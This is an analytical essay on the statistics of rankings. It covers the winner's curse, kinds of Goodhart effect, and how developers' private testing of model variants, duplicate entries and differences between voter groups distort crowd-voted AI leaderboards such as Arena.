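Selection favours items with a large systematic gap in the same way that it favours items with lucky errors. Suppose a site ranks 50 items, and measure everything in points from the average item. Quality, the systematic gap and sampling noise vary independently, each with a normal distribution. If their standard deviations are $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_N$, the expected quality of an item with a given score is

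$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_N^2} \times \text{score}$$

The fraction is quality's share of the score's total variance, which *Decision System Engineering* calls reliability. It is also the slope of the best straight line for predicting quality from score. That slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score, and the covariance is $\sigma_Q^2$ because the gap and the noise are unrelated to quality. For normal distributions, the line gives the exact average quality at each score. This holds for the winner too, because once its score is known, the other 49 items add no information about its quality.

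Suppose quality and the gap each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and noise has one of 6.3, as it would with 3,000 votes per item. The variances are 100, 100 and about 40, so scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{240}$, or 15.5. The highest of 50 normal draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked of 50 items scores about 35 points above average. Quality accounts for 100/240 of that, or 14.5 points, the gap for another 14.5, and noise for 6.

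| Votes per item | Winner's score | Quality | Systematic gap | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.3 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| 3,000 | 34.8 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 31.8 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0 |

More votes lower the winning score and slightly improve the winner's quality. Unlimited votes remove the effect of luck, but the winner still scores 32 points, about twice its quality. The winner usually isn't the best item. The best of the 50 items has an average quality of 22.5 points, so choosing by score gives up 8 points of quality with 3,000 votes and 6.6 with unlimited votes.

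The overstatement also grows with the number of items. With 500 items and 3,000 votes each, the winner would score 47 points above average, and 19.6 of those points would reflect quality. This winner would be better than the winner among 50 items, but its score would overstate its quality by 27 points instead of 20.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, which can't be estimated from the votes alone. The votes give the total variation in scores, and the standard-error formula gives the part due to noise, but the rest could be nearly all quality or mostly gap. If the gap's standard deviation were 3 points instead of 10, the winner would score 27 points above average, and 18 of those points would be quality. Telling these cases apart requires another measure of quality for at least some of the items.

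Quality and the gap may also be related. A skilled team might produce more accurate answers and also lay them out more attractively. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal result to this case. If $c$ is the covariance of quality and the gap, and there is no noise, quality's share of a very high score becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + c}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_G^2 + 2c}$$

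In the 50-item example the two variances are equal, so the share is one half whatever the covariance. But a higher covariance spreads the scores further apart. With unlimited votes, the winner's quality averages 19.5 points if the correlation between quality and the gap is 0.5, and 11.2 if it is −0.5, as when makers neglect accuracy to work on appearance.

Smith and Winkler recommend discounting high estimates, as the Bayesian average does. This lowers the top scores without changing the order if every item has the same number of votes, but it can change the order if the numbers differ. In the 50-item example, an item with 1,000 votes and a score of 40 has an expected quality of 12.5, while one with 10,000 votes and a score of 30 has an expected quality of 14.1, so the lower-scoring item is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the distributions, and here that includes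 the unknown spread of the gap.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

So far, this section has considered only the effect of choosing the highest score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and distinguish it from extremal, causal and adversarial effects, which can also break the link between a measure and its goal.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure, because selection favours high errors as well as high quality. Picking the best of 50 is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, says it seems to be the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, with Bayesian reasoning. These views are compatible because a sceptical discount can correct the estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't recover the 8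 points lost by not finding the best item.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary items fails among extreme ones. Suppose that, among answers of 50 to 400 words, the longer ones are usually more complete, so voters who favour length also tend to choose the better answer. In a much larger pool, the highest-scoring answers might run to 3,000 words, and most of the extra length might be padding. The relationship may have been a rough approximation from the start, or it may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. *Embedded Agency* considers this kind harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, and in this example nobody could have predicted the failure from the shorter answers alone.

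Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the items or the score, rather than just choose among the items. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems optimised against a learned score, suggests a case where informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Length then predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. A site can also raise a story's score directly by moving it to the front page, where it gets more likes because more people see it.

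A change can improve every item and still make the score less useful. Suppose bad grammar has made some stories worse and lost them votes, and then all the authors start using a grammar checker. The stories get better, but the remaining differences in votes depend less on quality and more on other things, such as readers' taste in subjects.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims takes advantage of the measure. For example, a model's supporters may cast hostile votes. Sometimes the people running the measure create the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If a photography site gives a monthly prize to its top-rated picture, entrants might ask their friends to vote. An entrant could also submit 30 nearly identical pictures and rely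 on one getting a lucky score, much as an AI developer can test several variants of a model in private and publish only the best.

That last tactic is adversarial in motive and regressional in how it works, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the four kinds often occur together. Telling them apart still helps in deciding what to do. Discounting high scores helps with the entrant's 30 pictures, but it won't show whether voters have started to reward padding.

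### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal distributions, the top-ranked item of 500 is better on average than the top-ranked item of 50, even though its score overstates its quality by more. That can change if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution predicts. Under a normal distribution, only about one error in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above the mean. Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than $x$ might fall as $1/x^3$, so doubling $x$ makes such an error only eight times rarer.

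Suppose one of the 50 items has a feature that adds 60 points to its score without improving its quality. With 3,000 votes per item, it will come first more than nine times in ten. When it does, its quality will average about 1 point above the mean, compared with 14.5 in the original example.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a score as the goal plus an error and examine whether score and goal stay correlated among the top-scoring items as selection becomes stricter. With normally distributed errors, the correlation falls towards zero, but very slowly. In the 50-item example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.65 across all items the same distributions could produce, and about 0.33 within the top tenth. The score is therefore a poorer guide to the order of the leading items, even though those items are still better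 than average.

When rating errors follow a power law, score and quality can be negatively correlated among the top items. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, and only items scoring at least 100 points make the list. An item with quality 0 needs an error of at least 100, and an item with quality 20 needs at least 80. Under this power law, errors above a given level average one and a half times that level. So among items that make the list, those with quality 0 have an average error of 150 and score 150 on average, while those with quality 20 have an average error of 120 and score 140.

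In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with a limited range of quality, stricter selection first raises the quality of the chosen items, then lowers it until they are no better than items chosen at random. They call it strong Goodhart when the correlation between score and quality turns negative, and weak Goodhart when it only falls close to zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi define the cases by what happens to quality as the score threshold rises, and add a benign one:

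| Outcome | What happens to quality | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises towards its maximum, and the score stays informative | Quality has a heavy tail and errors do not |
| Benign | Rises towards its maximum, but the correlation fades | Quality and errors are both normal |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Errors have a heavy tail and are independent of quality |
| Strong | Falls towards its minimum | Errors have a heavy tail and are largest for poor items |

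The strong case could arise on a story site if people who wrote the weakest stories were also the most likely to recruit thousands of friends to vote. Stricter selection would then favour the stories with the largest campaigns, and those stories would tend to be the weakest.

If quality and errors both have power-law tails, how well the score tracks quality among the top items depends on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score becomes an excellent guide there when quality has the heavier tail. For example, a few songs might be so much better than the rest that no error could plausibly explain their scores.

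El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If $\rho$ is the overall correlation between score and quality, choosing less than a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ of the items may be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is about 14%. I wouldn't apply this limit to ratings in general, because it comes from cases where quality has a limited range and errors follow a power law. In another of their examples, quality also had a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the errors, and the reversal began only at about one item in 4 million.

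A small pool of candidates also limits the damage, because it rarely contains an extreme error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that choosing the best of $n$ answers avoids the most severe Goodhart effects for a class of distributions with tails heavier than the normal distribution's but lighter than a power law's. The guarantee does not extend to a common method of training a model towards the score.

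On a site like Arena, sampling noise is unlikely to have a heavy tail, because each vote has little effect and the errors in a score based on thousands of independent votes are close to normal. The systematic gap isn't limited in this way, because one formatting trick or organised group of fans could move an item's score much further than anything moves its rivals' scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring the tails of real metrics as future work. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which studies how AI systems select among their own answers, tests more directly whether stricter selection is still helping, using a sample of answers with known true value to estimate how that value changes with score rank.

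## How much did private testing distort Arena's ranking?

In spring 2025, Arena became a real-world test of the winner's curse. AI companies had been entering variants of unreleased models under code names and seeing how each scored before deciding which to release. How much this inflates the published scores depends on the number of variants, the number of votes, and which votes count after the release.

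Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models by around the site's second anniversary.

Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, learned of private testing in November 2024, after asking why its Aya Expanse model appeared in so few battles. Singh and colleagues then audited the site. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, and they disclose its submissions to Arena. Another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models in the ranking. Arena had interests at stake too, because its ranking is valuable only if people trust it, and within months it was selling evaluations to some of the labs it ranks.

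### Twenty-seven code names

Singh and colleagues collected records of about 2 million battles and 243 public models. Arena's published data leaves out private variants, so to find those they also ran a program that entered about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025 and prompted the models to identify themselves. Responses from a model called "kronus", for example, identified Meta as its maker 73 times. Arena discards votes from battles in which a response reveals the model's identity, so this should not have affected the ranking.

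"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. OpenAI and Nvidia had two each, four other companies had one each, and Cohere had four, which it entered for this research. Meta had 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. None of the private variants came from academic labs.

A model can be wrong about who made it. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and two of Meta's 27 variants named Meta only once. A more serious limitation is that Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. They don't know whether Meta released its highest-scoring variant, or how many of the 27 were candidates for the same release. (The Llama 4 model that reached second place was one that Meta had customised for human preference, according to an Arena statement reproduced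 by Willison (2025).)

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger labs submit more because they build more models. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere had tested nothing privately before the audit, and at least some of the nine were part of it.

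Arena also rejected the charge that its policy was "unstated", because it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules limited the public leaderboard to models that other people could use (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. The old rules were therefore not explicit about the permission that mattered most in this dispute, and a small lab could easily have missed it.

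### Two pairs of submissions

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that answers questions about images, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 (95% interval 1,030 to 1,073) and the other 1,069 (1,046 to 1,088). Four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, and complained that the paper had left the intervals out. The paper's latest version includes them, and they support Arena on this point. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 15. Identical models would score at least 17 points apart in roughly a quarter of such trials.

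But a developer that keeps the better of two scores benefits from exactly this kind of noise. With standard errors of 11 points, the better score will be about 6 points too high on average. (Intervals this wide correspond to about 1,000 votes per copy. With 3,000 votes each, the advantage would be under 4 points.)

Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both were final candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some of Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,059 (1,036 to 1,077) and 1,097 (1,072 to 1,126), and nine other models ranked between them. These intervals also overlap, but barely, and luck alone would produce a 38-point gap about 3% of the time. Arena's voters probably preferred one variant, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points.

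### 100 points, 50 points or 11?

The largest number in the dispute came from a simulation, and the latest version of the paper gives two different results for it. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected top score.

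The 50-point figure is probably the corrected one. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* criticised an earlier simulation that showed a 100-point gain. That simulation drew scores at random from a normal distribution, without using any votes, and took the highest, so the result depended entirely on how widely the programmer chose to spread the scores. The latest version describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley-Terry model, and the 100-point figure looks like a leftover from the earlier simulation. The abstract of the 2025 conference version by Singh and colleagues mentions neither figure.

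Even the 50-point gain depends on how much the variants differ. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies that the variants' measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. A 100-point gain from 10 variants would imply a standard deviation of 65 points, which is very large for versions of one model. By comparison, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, put the first-placed model's win rate against the 20th at 58%, a lead of only 56 points.

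Arena simulated something different. It entered up to 50 identical models, using real Arena data to set up the simulation, and found that the highest score was about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes each. The standard-error formula gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, and the highest of 50 draws averages 2.25 standard errors above the mean:

$$2.25 \times 6.3 \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

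If 30% of votes were ties, this would fall to about 12 points, so Arena's estimate looks right for identical models.

For 27 identical variants, the formula gives about 13 points. Beyond the first few, adding variants matters little, since going from 27 to 50 adds less than 2 points. The number of votes matters more, since with 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

A 56-point lead over 19 places averages about 3 points per place, so 13 points of luck would be worth roughly four places near the top of the ranking. That is a far smaller effect than 100 points would have, but it could easily decide which company claims to have the leading model.

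### What fresh votes do to the luck

Arena also argued that the bias "quickly goes to zero" because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Whether this is true depends on what happens to the private votes.

Suppose a developer picks the best of 50 identical variants, each with $n_0$ private votes, and the chosen variant's score is too high by $b$ points on average. After release it collects $n_1$ fresh votes. Nobody selected the variant for how those votes turned out, so their errors average zero. If Arena pools all the votes and counts them equally, the average overstatement becomes

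$$b \times \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_1}$$

With $b$ at 14.2 points and 3,000 private votes, this gives:

| Fresh votes | Overstatement with all votes pooled (points) | Standard error with fresh votes only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | no score yet |
| 2,000 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 40,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Pooling the private votes with fresh ones reduces the overstatement caused by luck, but slowly. A model needs about 40,000 fresh votes, nearly as many as Arena's average model has, before the overstatement falls to 1 point. Fresh votes may also come in more slowly than the private ones did. Under LMArena's May 2025 rules, a model has a sampling weight of 5 until it reaches 3,000 votes, and after release the weight drops to 1, or to 3 if the model is in the top ten.

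Counting only the fresh votes removes the bias immediately, because none of those votes influenced the choice, but it makes the score noisier at first. If a developer tested only one model, there was no selection to correct, so dropping its 3,000 private votes would only make the score less precise. Dropping them makes sense for the best of 50 models, even with only 2,000 fresh votes, because the private votes would add more bias than precision.

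### Luck and preference

Arena and its critics were partly measuring different things. A developer that tests several variants can gain from luck, when the top-scoring variant happens to get favourable votes, or from finding the variant that voters actually prefer. Arena's 11 points are all luck, because its simulated models were identical. The 50 points in the paper combine luck with real preference, because those variants differed.

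*Feedback on Figure 7* also makes this objection, and adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers choose their best model. The formula for the best of 50 items can separate the two gains. The table assumes 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and compares the top scorer with the average variant.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Measured advantage of the top scorer | Part due to real preference | Part due to luck |
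|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 25 | 51.5 | 48.4 | 3.1 |

When the variants differ more, private testing gains the developer more points, but less of the gain is luck. Unlimited fresh votes would remove the gain from luck (last column) but not the gain from real preference (the column before it). If the simulated variants had 3,000 votes each, for example, about 47 of the 50 points would reflect real preference and would stay in the score.

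Nobody outside the companies knows which row is realistic. The two Aya-Vision-32B variants suggest a standard deviation of about 24 points, but that estimate comes from a single pair. The table also exaggerates what Arena's votes contribute, because it compares them with choosing at random. A developer that couldn't test on Arena would use its own tests and probably get part of the same gain.

Whether the lasting part is a distortion depends on what quality means. Arena told The Decoder that it's "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That follows if quality means what Arena's voters prefer, but if it means accuracy, the lasting gain also includes a systematic gap between rating and quality. If accuracy and attractive layout contributed equally and independently to the differences between variants, about 8.5 of the 16.9 lasting points in the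 third row would come from layout.

Private testing can also distort comparisons between companies even when every published score is accurate. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly weaker on average. The weaker family could still finish ahead when its developer could test several variants and the other developer submitted only one. If voters really did prefer the chosen variant, the ranking of those two models would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the company behind the winner makes better models in general.

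### Unequal exposure

The audit also found large differences in how often models appeared. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena's battle data and OpenAI's 20.4%. On their busiest days, individual models from those two companies appeared in up to 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

Those daily maximums are also subject to the winner's curse. The program sampled only about 150 battles a day, and a company with many models on the site for many days has more chances of an unusually high count. If a model's true rate were 10%, the highest of 50 daily estimates would average about 15.5%. This effect can't explain a rate of 34%, but it exaggerates the contrast with a company that had one model.

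Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open-source models. That figure excluded models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose makers don't publish everything behind them. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%. The latest version of the paper lists downloadable models and fully open ones separately, at 29.7% and 8.9%. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure.

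More battles don't raise a model's expected score. They make it more precise, which actually leaves less luck for a developer to select on. The advantage lies in the data, because Arena shares some of a developer's battles with it. (Singh and colleagues also trained models on Arena data and reported large gains on a related test, which Arena dismisses as evidence about its own ranking because an AI judge scored it.)

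### Models that stopped appearing

By spring 2025, Arena officially listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, most without any announcement. These included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Retiring a model can bias the ranking, but only if the kinds of requests visitors make change over time. In one simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If the two meet equally often on both tasks, B wins 55% of the battles and leads by 35 points. If the site instead retires D while nearly all requests are of the first kind, D's record stays at about 10% wins. That puts B 382 points ahead of D, and B is also overrated against the other models. In the full simulation, with four models and 2,000 battles, retiring D halfway through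 produced a completely different ranking.

The share of Arena's requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian but stopped appearing in 2023 would have gained almost nothing from that ability.

Retirement can also break the links between models that the Bradley-Terry calculation needs. Each group must have at least one win over the other, however the models are divided into two groups. If one group has won every battle between them, the best-fitting gap between the groups is infinite. When Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with too few links, four were ranked in the wrong places. They showed that Arena's retirements could cause such errors, but not that the retirements had done so. With hundreds of models and millions of votes, changing requests seem a more realistic worry than missing links.

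### What Arena changed

LMArena adopted some of the audit's recommendations in its policy of 27 May 2025. It stated openly that every developer may test multiple variants, and it promised to publish a list of retired models from June and every vote behind the leaderboard from July. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

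That label covered only part of the problem. A developer testing exactly 10 variants would avoid it, although the best of 10 would still score almost 10 points too high after 3,000 votes each. If Arena pooled the private and fresh votes, it would remove the label while 60% of the inflation from luck remained.

LMArena went further in July 2025, when it began giving less weight to common kinds of battles. This offsets unequal sampling but widens the confidence intervals. In September, it also replaced the provisional label with a "preliminary" one for any model that had been tested anonymously, even if the developer had tested only one.

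By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also had rules for models that appear on the site shortly before release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. This addresses another complaint in the audit, that nobody could be sure customers got the model that was ranked.

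Under its current policy, Arena keeps the preliminary label on a model until it has "enough" fresh votes, but doesn't say how many that is or whether the private votes are then dropped. Arena can exclude early votes. According to the LMArena changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but it gave no reason.

Other changes could make the distortion larger or harder to detect. Arena's lower minimum of 1,000 votes also applies to private variants, and a developer that stopped there would be choosing between scores with 1.7 times as much random error as at 3,000 votes. Arena now commits to publishing only "a fraction" of its data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how much private testing affects the ranking.

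Arena has not adopted the two recommendations aimed most directly at selection. Singh and colleagues wanted it to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. With three identical variants and 3,000 votes each, luck would add about 5 points to the best variant's score, compared with 13 for 27 variants. Arena still reports private results only to the developer, and the only limit it states on the number of variants is its system's capacity.

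### Entering the same model twice

Developers with several entries would still have an advantage if Arena published every score. Hays and colleagues studied the case where developers enter copies of a model without private testing or hidden results. They assumed ideal conditions for Arena, in which votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and only chance causes errors.

Each extra copy of a model gives a company another chance at first place. Suppose five companies each enter one model, and the models are equally good and receive equal numbers of votes. Each company has a 20% chance of ranking first. If one company enters a second copy, it holds two of the six entries, and its chance rises to 33%. Readers can see both scores, but the company can still advertise the higher one.

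A copy also adds an opponent, which slightly changes every other model's score and could in principle hurt the copy's own maker. Hays and colleagues prove that this side effect shrinks as votes accumulate, and that copying helps the maker when a model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. A company might count leading among downloadable models, or among cheap ones, as a win even without first place overall. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially after their makers entered one or a few copies.

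Their proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each developer to rank its own models before votes determine their scores. If the votes produce a different order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks A above B. If A scores 1,510 and B scores 1,490, both keep their scores. If those scores are reversed, both get 1,490. Either way, the developer's highest score is the one A earned, the same as if it had entered only A.

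The method works only if developers know roughly which of their own models is better, though in the simulations it improved the ranking even when part of their order was wrong. It would do nothing about private testing as Arena now runs it, because a developer that releases only one of its 27 variants has nothing to rank.

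## Does the ranking change when different people vote?

Arena's voters are self-selected. They have heard of the site, wanted to try it and stayed long enough to vote. If their preferences differ from those of the people who rely on the ranking, the difference becomes part of the systematic gap.

### Who turns up

Online product reviews show how much the choice to post a rating can matter. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. More than 70% of the reviews in each category gave four or five stars. Most products also had a smaller cluster of one-star reviews and few in between, so a chart of their ratings looks like a J. Even products that averaged three stars usually had peaks at both ends, so few of their reviewers thought them average.

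Hu and colleagues tested whether customers really do love or hate most of what they buy. They gave a music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, to 66 students and asked all of them to review it. Sixty did, and their ratings were very different from Amazon's.

| | Students | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| One star | 7% | 17% |
| Two to four stars | about 90% | under 40% |
| Five stars | 3% | almost half |

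Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy music they expect to like, so those who would dislike a CD rarely get to review it. And buyers with mild opinions often don't bother to write. (The students who felt most strongly about their ratings were also the most willing to post them.)

If people with mild opinions post fewer reviews, that can explain the two peaks but not Amazon's higher average. Suppose everyone had bought the CD, and people with one-star or five-star opinions were ten times as likely as anyone else to post a review. Because the students gave more ones than fives, their average would have fallen from 3.12 to about 2.7. Amazon's higher average therefore probably comes from who bought the CD, though the students may also have liked it less than other listeners. With 60 replies, 3% and 7% are only two and four people, so the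 general pattern is more reliable than the exact shares.

Pairwise voting on Arena avoids part of this problem, because visitors can't choose to see only the models they expect to like. They still choose whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote. Suppose 60% of younger voters prefer model A to model B, compared with 45% of older voters. If 80% of a site's voters are younger, A gets 57% of the votes, a lead of about 49 points on an Elo scale. But if only 30% of the models' future users are younger, A would get 49.5% of their votes, and B would be slightly ahead.

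If both age groups had preferred A equally often, the mix of ages would have made no difference. To judge how far a crowd score can mislead, we need to know who voted and how much the relevant groups disagree.

### What outsiders know about the voters

Little is public about who votes on Arena. In the site's founding paper, Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes them as self-selected and anonymous. The public dataset of 57,477 votes lists each request, the two answers and the result, but not the voter's age, country or occupation. Nobody can therefore use it to test LMArena's claim that its users resemble chatbot users in general.

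The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, whose operators openly acknowledge this problem. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the prompts in French. Visitors need no account, and the site doesn't ask about their age, job or education. This protects their privacy and makes it easy to take part, but it means the operators can't compare groups or weight the votes to match the French population.

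The operators believe their voters are more interested in AI and digital tools than most people, partly because they promote the site through schools and other institutions. They also expect few questions about confidential work, since they may publish any prompt. They advise treating leaderboard positions as "indicative rather than definitive".

The mix of voters could also change quickly. By February 2026, compar:IA had received about 300,000 visitors, and its operators expected a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students that year. If many of those students vote and their preferences differ from those of earlier visitors, an unchanged model could rise or fall on the leaderboard.

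### A different leader for each age group

Petrova and colleagues knew who the raters were in their study, HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK, in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each person chatted with two of 28 unnamed models at once, on any topic, for at least three turns. They then chose a model or a tie on five questions: overall winner, task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety.

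To analyse the answers, they extended the Bradley-Terry model so that it allows for ties and for differences between raters:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here $\nu$ sets how common ties are, and $\eta$ is A's advantage over B for a particular rater. This advantage is the difference between the two models' general strengths, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Many young people are also Democrats, for example, and estimating all the adjustments together helps to show whether a preference goes with age or with politics.

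Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model by this measure. But the order changed between groups, and age mattered most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of the same age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries. A site whose voters were mostly young Americans could therefore have ranked a different model first, however many votes it collected.

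Some of the movement is chance. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in fewer than 200 of them, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the political and ethnic groups were about as large as the age groups, and age still moved the ranks about twice as far. (The comparison is rough, because the statistical method shrinks small group differences towards zero.)

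Raters called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, and 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner without seeing any difference in trust. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations may not bring out such differences; the most common topics were health, sport, technology and cooking. Either way, the overall votes are weak evidence of which model is safer. The ties also leave less evidence for a ranking on trust. With about 24,000 comparisons spread over 378 possible pairs of models, the average pair had about 22 decisive votes on trust, compared with 57 on the overall winner.

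All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants and supplied the ones in this study. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers aren't enough. Its participants are self-selected too, since they signed up to do online studies for money. Petrova and colleagues weight their overall ranking to match census data, but the weighting can't correct for differences between people on Prolific and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

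HUMAINE didn't include Arena's voters, so it shows that the mix of voters can matter, but not how much it affects Arena. Because people chose their own topics, older raters may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things.

### Trained writers and general readers

Experiments on fiction avoid the problem of different topics by showing the same texts to different readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked 28 writers, mostly from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers.

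The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In one task, both groups chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to its style.

For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives the odds ratios for both rounds, where a ratio above 1 means the group preferred the AI text. It also gives the share of choices that went to the AI text and the agreement within each group, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

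| Task and readers | Odds ratio | AI text chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted AI** | | | |
| Quality, trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Style, trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| **Fine-tuned AI** | | | |
| Quality, trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Quality, general readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
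| Style, trained writers | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Style, general readers | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers must pick one of two passages, this is the square of the ordinary odds. If $p$ is the share of choices that go to the AI text,

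$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

So the trained writers' ratio of 0.13 means that they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. (The paper gives the shares for the fine-tuned model, which fit this formula. The shares for the prompted models come from applying it.)

On Arena's scale, the trained writers' choices put the prompted AI 177 points behind the human writers on quality, while the general readers' choices put it 52 points ahead. Changing the readers moved the result by 229 points on the same 150 pairs of passages, about four times the gap between first and 20th place on Arena. Arena's visitors probably differ much less from chatbot users in general than these two groups differ from each other, but the experiment shows how much a result can depend on who votes.

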